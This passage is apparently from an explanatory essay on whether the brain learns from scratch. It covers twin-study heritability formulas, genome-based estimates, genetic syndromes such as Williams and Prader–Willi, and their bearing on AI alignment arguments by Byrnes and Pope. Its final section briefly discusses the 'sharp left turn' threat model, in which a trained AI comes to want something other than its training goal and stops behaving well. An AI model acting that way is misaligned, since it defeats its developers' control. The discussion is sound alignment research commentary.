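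Heritability also depends on time and place. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer points out in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that we can ask how much income varies in the United States in 2025, but not how much income varies in general. Heritability is a ratio of two such amounts of variation, so no trait, including intelligence, has a single true heritability.

### The twin formulas

Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that differs between people. A classic twin study compares how similar identical twins are to each other with how similar fraternal twins are. It measures similarity with a correlation, which is 1 if one twin's score perfectly predicts the other's and 0 if twins are no more alike than strangers.

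The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out the usual model, which divides the variation in a trait into parts that add up to 1:

- A, for the added-up effects of many separate genes
- C, for the environment that siblings have in common, such as their parents' income
- E, for everything else, including luck, illness, separate friends and errors of measurement

Identical twins share all of A and all of C, while fraternal twins share half of A and all of C. Writing r for the correlation:

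r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A, and the other parts follow:

A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

E = 1 − r(identical)

Suppose that identical twins correlate 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins 0.25. Then A is 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, C is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and E is 0.50. Genes account for half of the variation and the shared home for none of it.

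Now suppose that the fraternal correlation is only 0.15. The formulas give A = 0.70 and C = −0.20, which is impossible, since the shared home can't account for less than none of the variation. The usual explanation is that genes don't simply add up. If a trait depends on having two particular variants together, fraternal twins will match much less often, because the chance that they share both is only about a quarter (½ × ½). Adding a term D for such non-additive effects, and assuming that C is zero, gives:

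A + D = 0.50

½A + ¼D = 0.15

The solution is A = 0.10 and D = 0.40. Total heritability is then 0.50, not 0.70, and most of it comes from combinations of genes.

Personality data can show this pattern. Byrnes cites a large study of neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood, in which identical twins correlated 0.42 to 0.49 but ordinary siblings only 0.07 to 0.14. He thinks genes' effects usually combine through the traits they influence rather than inside cells. For example, thrill-seeking and fragile bones might multiply each other's effect on the risk of sports injuries, even though the genes involved never act in the same tissue.

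The formulas also assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins', except where the twins' own genes make them so. Researchers have tested this by studying twins whose parents were wrong about which kind they were, and the results broadly support the assumption. Turkheimer, whose book Byrnes quotes at length, takes this as a reason neither to dismiss twin studies nor to "obsess over the second decimals".

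### How large are the estimates?

Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined 2,748 publications on twins, covering 17,804 traits, and found an average heritability of 0.49. The shared environment usually had a negligible effect. Miller cites another meta-analysis from the same year that estimated the heritability of the main personality traits at about 0.40. He regards these traits as close to values, since an extravert values company and an agreeable person values kindness.

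Miller cites a review that put the heritability of intelligence at about 0.20 in infancy and 0.80 in adulthood, while the effect of the shared home declined. He also cites a study that found the same pattern for kind and helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven.

The evidence on political and religious values is more mixed. According to Byrnes, twin research finds that the shared environment has a strong effect on which party people identify with and which religion they belong to, but not on how liberal or conservative they are overall. There is much less evidence from DNA. Miller acknowledged in 2022 that there were not yet good genome-wide studies of political, religious or moral values.

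Studies that measure DNA directly tend to give lower heritability estimates than twin studies. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database, to test whether people with more similar DNA also had more similar traits. The average heritability across 34 traits was 0.284. The study also estimated heritability from relatives in the same database, using a model that allowed for non-additive effects and for people's tendency to choose similar partners.

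| Trait | Estimate from relatives | Estimate from whole genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 |
| Education | 0.409 | 0.347 |
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning with new problems) | 0.405 | 0.328 |
| Ever having smoked | 0.248 | 0.174 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.185 |
| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 |

On average, the heritability estimated from genomes was 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Hereditarians, who attribute most differences between people to genes, declared victory because geneticists had found the "missing heritability" in the DNA. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* recounts that their opponents declared victory too.

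The geneticist Sasha Gusev makes the opponents' case in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. He compares the whole-genome study with two that used differences within families. One uses the randomness in which genes children inherit from their parents, and the other uses chance variation in how much DNA pairs of siblings share. Both avoid confusing the effects of genes with those of the surroundings that relatives share. Each gave an average heritability of about 0.30, whereas twin studies of the same kinds of trait give 0.50 to 0.60. Gusev concludes that twin studies overstate heritability roughly twofold.

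Heritability estimates for intelligence and education are especially uncertain. In the whole-genome study, they fell from 0.48 to 0.61 down to 0.32 to 0.34 after the team adjusted for ancestry and place of birth, while the estimate for height barely changed. Gusev doubts that anyone knows whether this adjustment goes far enough. A comparison of about 80,000 sibling pairs estimated the heritability of education at 0.076, with a margin of error that includes zero and extends to about 0.27.

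Byrnes, who wrote before the whole-genome results appeared, draws a different conclusion about personality and mental health. He thinks twin studies are roughly right about the total influence of genes, and that DNA studies miss most of it because they add up the effects of single variants. Gusev replies that the sibling method would pick up interactions between genes, yet gave the same average as the method that would not. But most of the traits in those studies were bodily measurements, for which Byrnes also expects the effects of genes to add up. The heritability of neuroticism estimated from relatives, 0.212, is about half the usual twin estimate for personality. This could mean that interactions matter or that something other than genes makes identical twins alike.

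Turkheimer agrees with Gusev that heritability estimates from twin studies are almost certainly too high, and suspects that even 0.30 will prove too high for intelligence. He adds that there is plenty of evidence that the influence of genes on human behaviour is never zero. Shard theorists therefore have to explain heritable values whichever estimates are right, though the lower ones leave them less to explain.

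### Miller's critique and the replies

Miller read shard theory as close to a blank slate, in which people inherit a few simple reward circuits that are the same in everyone and acquire the rest from family, culture and media. On that reading, heritability should be low and fall as experience accumulates, but it often rises. Some heritable traits, such as sexual jealousy, voting and parenting style, appear only late in life, which is hard to explain if genes act only before birth.

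Pope was surprised by this reading. His rough guess was that genes explain about 50% of the variation in any given trait, including values. He said shard theory concerns how genes influence values, and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Byrnes said he finds twin studies compelling and often brings them up. Traits that appear late in life pose no special problem for either theory, because both Turner and Byrnes allow reward circuits to change with age.

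Pope and Turner's replies answer the logical objection, but Miller had some basis for his reading, because they do call the innate reward circuitry "crude". If inherited differences in reward help explain why one person becomes more conservative than another, the circuitry must respond, directly or indirectly, to much more than sugar. So heritability is relevant to whether the reward circuitry is crude or intricate, but it doesn't directly show what the cortex contains at birth.

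Miller's evidence from other animals also shows that behaviour can be heritable without innate content in the cortex, though he didn't intend it to. He cites a review of 476 estimates from many species, which found an average heritability of 0.24 for behaviours such as aggression, boldness and parenting. The figure was just as high for invertebrates, which have no cortex, as for vertebrates.

Miller's evidence about the human cortex is more direct. Brain-scanning studies of twins and other relatives find that genes influence how thickly nerve fibres are insulated and how strongly regions are connected throughout the neocortex. He thought this contradicted the assumption that the cortex starts out randomly wired.

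Byrnes and Turner replied that Miller had overlooked the word "locally", since the hypothesis leaves the large-scale wiring to genes. One of Miller's studies divided the cortex into 39 regions of about 400 million neurons each. Scans that coarse can't show whether genes determine which neighbouring neurons connect to each other, so they are evidence against a uniformly random cortex but not against a locally random one.

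Miller also objected to calling all of this learning. Lungs need air at certain pressures to grow properly, but nobody says they learn their structure from the atmosphere. In his view, evolution lets genes rely on anything dependable in the environment, such as gravity or the behaviour of solid objects, and the word "learned" discourages people from asking what a trait evolved to do.

The comparison works for features of the world that never change, but it works less well when different experience produces different content. The monkeys that saw hands but no faces developed areas for hands and none for faces, whereas lungs don't become some other useful organ in unusual air. Miller's warning is still useful, because a learned preference can have an evolutionary function if genes built the reward that trains it.

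### Routes from genes to values

Mathematical ability seems to be heritable, but Turner argues that genes probably don't specify it directly. Our ancestors had little use for algebra, so natural selection is unlikely to have built a circuit for it. Genes must influence it by some more general means, and Turner expects the same to be true of many biases and values. This could work in several ways, none of which requires useful content in the newborn cortex.

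People may inherit different reward functions, which give different strengths to the same basic rewards, such as company, novelty or status. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes calls this a major reason why adult personalities are heritable. It is hard to say which rewards lead to which values. Byrnes imagines a person whose innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas, but admits that he doesn't know what sort of reward function could do that.

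**Learning settings.** Genes could affect how fast an area learns or how strongly curiosity competes with hunger and fear. Jacob Cannell argues that the brain probably has many such settings and that small inherited differences in them could have large effects over a lifetime. Turner suggests that better settings in whichever regions come to handle mathematics could explain why mathematical ability runs in families.

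**Large-scale wiring.** People with stronger connections between two brain regions may find certain patterns easier to learn. This could also affect what they like, because people tend to enjoy and practise what comes easily.

If rewards change as the body matures, a gene that delays puberty would change how much a teenager has learned before sexual rewards become strong. Cannell speculates that late maturity combined with high curiosity explains much of the variation in abstract intelligence, but he offers no test of this.

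**The body and its surroundings.** One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a small, weak child has more reason to fear aggressive people and dangerous games, and so may learn to be more anxious. In that case the child inherits the body and learns the anxiety. Surroundings can amplify such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from Dickens and Flynn, in which tall, athletic children receive more basketball coaching. Identical twins raised apart could both become good players because coaches picked both of them, and a twin study would count the whole resemblance as genetic.

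The coaching example shows why the routes are hard to separate. A slight difference in temperament at birth could lead children to choose different friends, books and jobs, which reward different behaviour. By adulthood the twin formulas would assign the entire effect to A, although most of the content came from experience.

### Identical twins with random brains

A simple model shows that random starting points are compatible with heritability. Suppose that each learner keeps one number, its estimate of how enjoyable company is. The number starts at random, so even identical twins begin with unrelated estimates. After every evening in company, the learner receives a reward and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards it:

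new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The reward is an inherited weight plus luck, such as whether the conversation happened to be good. Genes control only the weight, which is the same in identical twins and correlates 0.5 between fraternal twins. Luck differs between twins and from one evening to the next.

Each evening leaves nine tenths of the old estimate, so after n evenings the random starting value has only 0.9ⁿ of its original influence, which is 35% after 10 evenings and about 0.5% after 50. Meanwhile the estimate drifts towards the inherited weight, though luck still makes it fluctuate.

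To get figures, let the starting estimates and the inherited weights both have a variance of 1. Let the luck of a single evening have a variance of 19, which is enough for its accumulated effect on a settled estimate to have a variance of 1 as well. If g stands for the fraction of the way that learning has gone, 1 − 0.9ⁿ, the correlation between identical twins is:

r(identical) = g² / (1 + g²)

The correlation between identical twins is 0 before any learning, 0.30 after 10 evenings and 0.50 after 50. The correlation between fraternal twins is always half as large. The settled learners therefore match the worked example above, with a heritability of 0.50 and no effect of the shared home, even though they all started with useless content.

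Heritability also rises with experience, as it does for intelligence, and Byrnes explains it in a similar way. A sheltered child may never hear an argument for authoritarianism, but an adult has met more people and read more, so they are more likely to have come across whatever suits their innate rewards.

The model shows only that preferences can be heritable even if the brain learns from scratch. It assumes that everyone goes out equally often and that the inherited weight attaches precisely to company, though making that attachment is the difficult part in a real brain. Identical twins could also end up alike if their starting estimates were innate instead of random, so we can't infer from the final correlations which kind of estimate the learners started with.

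### Why do parents have so little lasting effect?

Byrnes argues that reward could shape values even if the shared home has only small effects on them. Many people assume that reward learning would give parents a large influence, since parents praise and punish their children for years. But this inference requires that what a child learns stays fixed after the child leaves home and that parents control the child's reward, and Byrnes doubts both.

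The model can represent parents' approval or disapproval as an amount added to each evening's reward while a child lives at home, here the first 50 evenings. This amount is the same for both twins and varies between families as much as the inherited weights do.

| Stage | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes (A) | Shared home (C) | The rest (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
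| After 10 evenings at home | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| After 50 evenings at home | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 10 evenings after leaving | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 50 evenings after leaving | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Parents have as much influence as genes while their children live with them, and almost none soon afterwards. The children learn only from reward, both before and after they leave. The parents' influence fades because the children keep learning in places where they no longer get their parents' approval.

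Byrnes thinks this is mostly how people work. Over a lifetime they change jobs, cities, friends and partners, trying many ways of living and keeping those that suit their innate rewards. He points to rapid cultural change as evidence that people don't simply keep what their parents taught them. For example, most American mothers stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-20th century.

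He also doubts that parents control much of the reward even at home. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts may reward them thousands of times a day, as they occur. Parents may offer praise a few times a day, often without knowing what the child was thinking, and the child may not enjoy it. Miller reached a compatible view from evolutionary theory, suspecting that the circuits for the most important rewards resist manipulation because otherwise other people would exploit them.

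Some early learning does last, including regional accents, some childhood phobias, and party and religious labels. Byrnes argues that people soon try out obvious options such as dishonesty or vanity, but may never come across an unusual hobby or a small town unless somebody introduces them to it. Parents can therefore have a lasting effect by making an option familiar. If so, the shared home should matter most for options that people rarely meet by chance, which could be tested. Party labels don't fit this explanation well, because American adults all know that both parties exist. Byrnes treats them separately, as defaults that people pick up from their local culture and have little reason to change.

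One of his readers thought he had underestimated how much childhood can limit what comes later. In principle a person could explore every way of living, but there are so many that a lifetime may be too short to get far from the starting point.

The twin results cover only the range of homes in the studies. Few of those homes involve severe neglect or extreme poverty, and international adoption from a poor country to a rich one raises adult intelligence scores. The results also do not rule out small benefits from good parenting, which are hard to detect among so much other variation.

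### What heritability can and cannot test

Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, so it doesn't reflect content that everyone inherits equally. If every baby were born with the same working face detector in its cortex, a twin study of that detector would find a heritability of zero. High heritability doesn't show that the cortex contains inherited content either, because inherited differences in reward, learning settings or physique can also produce it.

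A value can be highly heritable and still depend on culture. Most twin studies compare people within one society, and a change that affects everyone shifts the average without changing who is above or below it. American opinion on gay marriage changed a lot within a few decades, too fast for genes to be the cause, but it could have been equally heritable before and after.

Even so, the findings rule out the theory that people differ in their values only because their parents rewarded different things. They also count against any version of shard theory in which everyone has the same innate rewards, learning settings and body. Neither Byrnes nor Pope and Turner hold such a view, but given this evidence, they need to explain how inherited differences lead to particular values, which they have done only in outline.

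The variation that genes don't explain is also hard to interpret. Random wiring could help explain why identical twins differ, but so could illness, friendships or careless questionnaire answers, and the formulas group all of these under E.

The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the problem to the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued in 1974 that dividing up the variation in a trait does not separate its causes. Turkheimer calls the modern version of this problem the "mechanism gap", because researchers know essentially nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in human behaviour. Most of the variants they have found are common and have tiny effects, and thousands contribute to a single trait. Rare mutations and deletions that drastically change one ability or motive are more promising to study, because researchers can examine how a single known change affects the brain.

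## What do genetic syndromes reveal about built-in abilities and motives?

In a genetic syndrome, one known change to the DNA, such as a missing piece of a chromosome, has large and often uneven effects on body and mind. Someone may talk fluently but be unable to copy a simple drawing, or may never stop feeling hungry. If losing a few genes damages one ability and spares the rest, those genes may have built the ability into the brain, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

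To count against learning from scratch, a genetic syndrome would have to do more than produce an uneven profile of abilities. It would have to cause a narrow deficit or gain in something the cortex, striatum or cerebellum does, before the child could have learned the ability. No change to reward, to the senses, or to the settings and large-scale wiring of a learning system could be able to produce the same deficit or gain.

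The last condition is hard to meet because a fault in a general-purpose gene can have a very specific effect. *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1998) describes a Costa Rican family in which half the members went deaf, starting at about age ten. The faulty gene, which the press called a gene for hearing, helps organise the fibres that keep cells rigid throughout the body. Only the sound-detecting cells of the ear were sensitive enough for the slight fault to matter.

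### Williams syndrome and the modular reading

People with Williams syndrome lack 26 to 28 neighbouring genes on one of their two copies of chromosome 7. The syndrome affects about one birth in 7,500, and the average IQ is between 50 and 60, according to *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Many people with the syndrome speak fairly well and score in the normal range at matching photographs of faces, but do extremely badly at matching the angles of lines.

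People with Williams syndrome are also unusually friendly. In the news story *Friendly to the Extreme*, the psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg describes babies who stare into people's faces and four-year-olds who befriend any stranger within minutes. But people with the syndrome often struggle to keep friends, and many have phobias or general anxiety.

Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. They usually infer that different parts of the brain handle the two. In *Words and Rules* (1999), Steven Pinker applied this reasoning to genes. He compared Williams syndrome with specific language impairment, in which children have trouble with grammar although their intelligence seems normal. He argued that the genes behind Williams syndrome impair intelligence and spare grammar, while those behind specific language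 impairment do the reverse. He took this as a sign that language is a specialisation of the brain.

In *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes*, Karmiloff-Smith (2001) objects that the inference works only for adults whose brains developed normally before an injury. A child with a deletion has had it since conception, so the whole brain has developed differently. She also disputes that the supposedly spared abilities are normal. People with Williams syndrome scored at chance when her group tested them on faces that differed in the spacing of their features, but they did as well as anyone when a single feature gave the answer. Most people find faces much harder to recognise upside down, but people with Williams syndrome did equally well either way. They seem to reach normal scores by studying details one at a time.

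Their grammar has gaps too, for example in sentences with embedded clauses. Karmiloff-Smith adds that IQ scores make their fluency look more surprising than it is. An adult with an IQ of 51 may have a mental age of seven, and most children have acquired the bulk of their language by age five.

Genetic studies haven't shown that there is a spatial module either. One team linked the loss of a copy of the gene LIMK1 to poor spatial skills after finding both in a family with a much smaller deletion than the one that causes Williams syndrome. But Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues examined four people who lacked a copy of LIMK1 and did not have Williams syndrome, and none had the syndrome's typical gap between verbal and spatial ability. One of them, an eight-year-old girl, lacked a copy of 13 of the 17 genes then known in the region and had above-average intelligence. Chen and colleagues still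 count LIMK1 as a contributor, but they report that patients who keep two neighbouring genes, GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, have better spatial skills than other patients.

### How a small difference could grow

Karmiloff-Smith's account, neuroconstructivism, holds that innate starting points exist but are less specific than modules. A mechanism may begin as "domain-relevant", her term for one that suits one kind of input better than others but can handle several. It becomes specialised by repeatedly processing the kind it suits best. A gene that slightly changes the timing of development, the density of neurons or how easily they fire could then have a large effect on one adult ability and little on another.

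She illustrates this with a computer model built by Randall O'Reilly and James McClelland. Byrnes cites O'Reilly as a supporter of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. The network had two channels that received identical input, but activity changed quickly in one and slowly in the other. With training, the fast channel came to represent where objects were, and the slow one came to represent what they were. Damage to the trained network could therefore remove one ability and leave the other, even though the designers had built in neither. Byrnes would call the difference in speed a hyperparameter.

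The model shows that such a path is possible, but not that children with Williams syndrome follow it. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2005) also argue in *Can Developmental Disorders Reveal the Component Parts of the Human Language Faculty?* that the differences between abilities in these disorders are finer than genes could plausibly specify, so development must contribute. The number of genes can't prove this, because genes can encode rules that produce fine detail.

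### Toddlers compared with adults

Adults with Down syndrome tend to have weaker language than adults with Williams syndrome but cope better with number. If this difference reflects modules that were intact or damaged from the start, it should be visible early in life. Paterson, Brown and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Cognitive modularity and genetic disorders* by comparing children with the two syndromes.

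*Language and number in Down syndrome* (Paterson, 2001) describes how the children were tested. Those in both groups were about two and a half years old on average, with a mental age of about 16 months. In the word test, an experimenter named one of two pictures and timed how long the child looked at each. In the number test, children saw cards with two objects until these were familiar, then saw a card with two new objects beside a card with three.

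| | Toddlers | Older children and adults |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding words | Both groups looked longer at the named picture, and both were equally delayed | Williams group ahead |
| Number | Williams group looked longer at three objects; Down group did not | Down group ahead at comparing sets of dots |

The adult profile was therefore missing in toddlers, which counts against Pinker's inference from adult abilities to inborn modules. But the groups were small, with 15 Williams toddlers in the word test and 13 in the number test, and the adults were different people taking different tests. The word test measured understanding of single words, whereas Pinker had singled out grammar. By two and a half, children have also developed a long way from their state at birth.

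The number result has since become harder to interpret. Van Herwegen, Ansari and colleagues (2008), in *Small and large number processing in infants and toddlers with Williams syndrome*, note that young infants can tell small numbers apart only when something else, such as the total area of the objects, changes too. The toddlers with Williams syndrome they tested could tell two objects from three under those conditions, but could not tell eight from 16 when the team controlled for area, so the difficulty with number may be present early after all.

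The word result is more robust, but two explanations fit it. An inborn language system might mature late, as puberty does, or the children might catch up through practice. Infants with Williams syndrome spend far more time than others attending to faces and speech, according to Karmiloff-Smith. An inherited desire for company could therefore give them years of extra practice at the things they later do best, which would be learning from scratch with an altered reward. This doesn't explain their poor spatial skills. Unusual eye movements in infancy and reduced grey matter in the visual-spatial regions are better candidates for that.

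### A gene for friendliness?

Studies of mice help to locate the source of the sociability. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* reports that mice with one working copy of Gtf2i, the mouse version of GTF2I, instead of two are reliably more sociable. They are also clumsier, more anxious and more sensitive to sound, so the gene affects much more than sociability. Domestic dogs, which are friendlier than wolves, have structural changes in the same gene and its neighbour GTF2IRD1.

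Other genes contribute. Mice missing a different part of the region, but with both copies of Gtf2i, were more interested in other mice on one test. In *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (2023), Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues restored Gtf2ird1 in mice. Some movement and sensory problems improved, but the mice remained unusually sociable.

Some people have three copies of the region instead of two. If the genes' effects depended simply on the number of copies, these people should be the opposite of people with Williams syndrome, and in some ways they are. Many are anxious, including about social situations, and their speech is often delayed. *The sociability spectrum* presents the two conditions as opposites and reports autism diagnoses in over 90% of people with the duplication. *7q11.23 Microduplication Syndrome*, which examined a small group, suggests that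 autism affects only a small proportion and finds a wide range of anxiety disorders, "not necessarily social anxiety". Mice with an extra copy of Gtf2i are no less sociable than normal mice. The effect of losing a copy is well established, but it is not well established that an extra copy has the opposite effect.

Several findings suggest that the deletion changes what people find rewarding or frightening. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* reports that people with the syndrome learn better when the feedback is social. Hinterthuer's *Williams Syndrome Kids Show No Racial Bias* describes an experiment by Andreia Santos and colleagues in which children with the syndrome did not show the preference for their own race that other children show. The same children did hold the usual gender stereotypes, so they could evidently learn stereotypes. One possible reason they hadn't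 learned racial ones is that they lacked the fear of strangers that helps children learn them.

The debate over shard theory has focused mainly on twins and ordinary variation and has made little use of these syndromes. One reader of *Friendly to the Extreme* did ask what it would mean for human values if genes strongly determined warmth and altruism. The syndrome offers better evidence about warmth than about altruism, since wanting company is not the same as wanting to help.

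One mouse experiment fits Byrnes's division of the brain less well. Researchers deleted Gtf2i only in excitatory neurons of the forebrain, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and the mice still became more sociable. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* describes defects in the insulation around their nerve fibres, which affected how the fibres carried signals. Byrnes places social drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, yet here a change elsewhere was enough to strengthen one. He could reply that the Steering Subsystem evaluates thoughts using signals that start in the cortex, so faulty transmission would alter its evaluations. Two drugs, clemastine and 4-aminopyridine, improved the behaviour, which suggests that the deletion changed how the circuits work, since a drug is unlikely to replace missing innate knowledge.

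### Hunger, laughter and speech

Prader–Willi syndrome most clearly affects reward. It results from the loss of genes on chromosome 15 that are active only on the copy from the father. Affected babies are floppy and feed poorly, but during childhood most develop a hunger that eating doesn't satisfy, and families often have to lock away food. Researchers trace this hunger largely to the hypothalamus, which would also explain the syndrome's low growth hormone and incomplete puberty, but they don't fully understand the mechanism.

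People with the syndrome learn where food is kept, plan how to get it and hide what they take. Their genes don't supply that knowledge, only a motive strong enough to drive the learning and planning. The delayed onset of the hunger also supports Byrnes and Turner's claim that innate rewards can change with age. But hunger begins with the state of the body, so the syndrome can't show whether genes could attach a feeling to an abstract idea.

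Prader–Willi syndrome may also improve a narrow ability. Elisabeth Dykens reported in 2002 that children with the syndrome did better at jigsaw puzzles than typically developing children of their age. Many of them love puzzles, so practice could account for some of the advantage. Researchers would need to find the advantage in children who had never done a puzzle before treating it as innate.

Angelman syndrome involves the same stretch of chromosome 15, but the mother's copy of one gene, UBE3A, is missing or faulty. Most neurons switch off the father's copy, so they have no working one. Children with the syndrome have severe intellectual disability, little or no speech and often seizures. In mice without the maternal copy, Yashiro and colleagues (2009) found that synapses in the visual cortex did not mature normally with visual experience. This looks like a fault in learning itself, which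 would explain why the syndrome affects so many abilities. The children also smile and laugh a great deal, particularly around other people, so the loss may affect reward as well.

The KE family in London seemed to offer a much more specific case. About half its members, over three generations, had severe difficulty with speech. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported that they had trouble with grammatical rules such as those for tense and plurals, and the press soon wrote of a grammar gene. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1995) found much wider problems, including difficulty making sequences of mouth movements and lower average scores on non-verbal tests.

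Cecilia Lai and colleagues (2001) traced the condition to a single changed letter in FOXP2, a gene that regulates other genes. It is active in the lungs as well as in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Mice given the family's mutation were slow to learn motor skills and had abnormal plasticity in the striatum and cerebellum. Young zebra finches copied their tutor's song inaccurately when researchers reduced the gene's activity in part of the striatum. Most of this evidence suggests a problem with learning and controlling sequences of movement, which could have led to the family's grammatical errors. Karmiloff-Smith had proposed a similar process in 1998, in which an early difficulty in hearing rapid sounds might later disrupt grammar. The evidence doesn't exclude a more direct effect on grammar.

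### Why no syndrome removes a single concept

None of these syndromes meets all the conditions for innate content, but this is only weak evidence against it. Building an inborn face detector in the cortex would probably take hundreds of genes that also do other jobs, so losing any one of them would cause widespread problems whether or not the detector existed. The closest candidate may be inherited face blindness, in which several members of a family cannot recognise faces but otherwise see and think normally. A subtle fault in learning or early vision could also cause this, and researchers would need to show that the difference is present in newborns.

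The syndromes reveal more about motives than about abilities. They show that small genetic changes can greatly strengthen the desire for company or food, whatever a child's upbringing. This fits Byrnes's view, but it also fits a view in which the cortex has innate content too.

Further experiments on Gtf2i could separate the two more clearly. Researchers could delete the gene only in the hypothalamus and brainstem and compare those mice with mice that lack it only in the forebrain. They could also raise forebrain-deletion mice alone and record their first response to another mouse. If cortical neurons already distinguished mice from other moving animals, and silencing those neurons removed the extra interest, the deletion would have exposed something closer to innate content.

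## What happens to the arguments about AI values if the hypothesis is wrong?

Programmers can start an artificial network with random weights whether or not the cortex learns from scratch. The hypothesis therefore matters to AI only where an argument uses people as evidence about how a future system would work or how values could form in one. Four arguments do this, and their conclusions are that designers of a brain-like AI will have to steer it by reward, that simple rewards can produce rich and fairly stable values, that engineers could copy the brain's learning algorithm fairly soon, and that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training.

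Byrnes limits his conclusions in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* to a hypothetical system that would learn and think on similar principles to the human brain. Its programmers would write an explicit reward function to do the job of innate drives in people. He calls today's language models "profoundly different" because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human writing. He warns against drawing conclusions about one kind of system from the other.

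Pope applies the human evidence more widely. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that brains and language models both learn mainly by prediction, with a little reinforcement learning on top. He cited studies that compared brain activity with a language model's internal activity while both processed the same text. A simple mathematical conversion of the model's activity predicted the brain's activity, much more accurately than it did with an untrained model. These results suggest that brains and language models represent language in similar ways, but not that they would acquire similar motives.

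### What each argument needs

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes notes that a concept such as "cure Alzheimer's" would be somewhere in a brain-like AGI's unlabelled store of knowledge, and that it might not exist early in training. Programmers would therefore have to influence what the system wants through its reward function.

This argument depends little on neuroscience, because any system that learns its concepts from a random start has the same problem. The brain matters only as an example: if people also learn their abstract concepts, human drives are a case of a reward function steering such a learner.

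The argument assumes that developers can't simply find the concept by inspecting the trained system. Byrnes gives four reasons for doubting that they could, none of which depends on what a newborn's cortex contains. Some knowledge, such as a charismatic salesperson's habits, may be hard to describe. Developers would have millions of entries to examine. The system would keep changing as it learned, so they would have to pause it repeatedly. A less careful competitor that never paused would get ahead.

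Pope describes one way to steer a model using a concept it has learned, without having to search for that concept. Researchers labelled passages of a language model's training text according to whether the behaviour in them was good or bad. The model learned which kind of text went with which label, so supplying the "good" label later made it produce the better kind. The method would be harder to apply to a system that learns mostly from its own experience, which arrives without labels.

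The argument from simple rewards needs much more. Pope wants AI systems to form values by a process as close as possible to the human one. He compares this to copying a painting by hand, which reproduces the colours less exactly than a photograph but may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork, even if nobody had thought to measure it. Since we don't fully know what our values consist of, he would rather repeat the process that produced them than try to specify the result.

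He also thinks the process is robust. Blind and sighted people have much the same values, although their experience differs greatly and evolution probably had little chance to adapt the brain to blindness. He says people who have had only one hemisphere since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else.

For people's good behaviour to count as evidence about reward, the parts of the brain that learn must start without values of their own. The innate rewards must also be simple, and learning from scratch doesn't establish that. Byrnes accepts the hypothesis but thinks the rewards are complicated. Even if both conditions hold, reward might not fully explain people's good behaviour. *Alignment is social* treats getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal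 and colleagues point out that AI systems are still not bound by the norms and institutions that constrain people.

The case for copying the algorithm depends on the difference between a learning method and what it learns. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that understanding the brain well enough to build a brain-like AGI is far easier than understanding everything about the brain, and compares it to knowing how to train an image classifier. He also finds it hard to see how an extremely complicated, special-purpose algorithm could have let people invent quantum mechanics, for which their ancestors had no use. He finds it more plausible that the algorithm relies on broad regularities, such as the fact that things are often made of other things.

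This argument requires most human competence to come from learning, but Byrnes says it doesn't require every area of the cortex to run the same algorithm. He expects brain-like superintelligence in 5 to 25 years, but allows that it could take more or less time.

Some AI safety researchers draw a disputed analogy between evolution and AI training. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so these researchers infer that training a system towards a goal may not make it want that goal. They also expect AI abilities to grow rapidly, as human abilities did, in a "sharp left turn" after which the AI might no longer behave well.

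Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, answers that evolution and AI training work too differently to be compared this way. Animals take billions of learning steps in a lifetime, but what a generation learned is lost when it dies, and selection then only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. According to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, he explains the human jump by arguing that culture let people keep part of what earlier generations had learned.

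Pope's point about lost learning holds even if the hypothesis is wrong, because nobody inherits a parent's memories on any account of the cortex. The hypothesis supports a further claim, that evolution did not write values into the parts of the brain that learn. Even if that claim is true, the contraception example still has some force, because evolution would then resemble a designer who chooses a reward function and gets a learner that wants something else.

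### Four ways of being wrong

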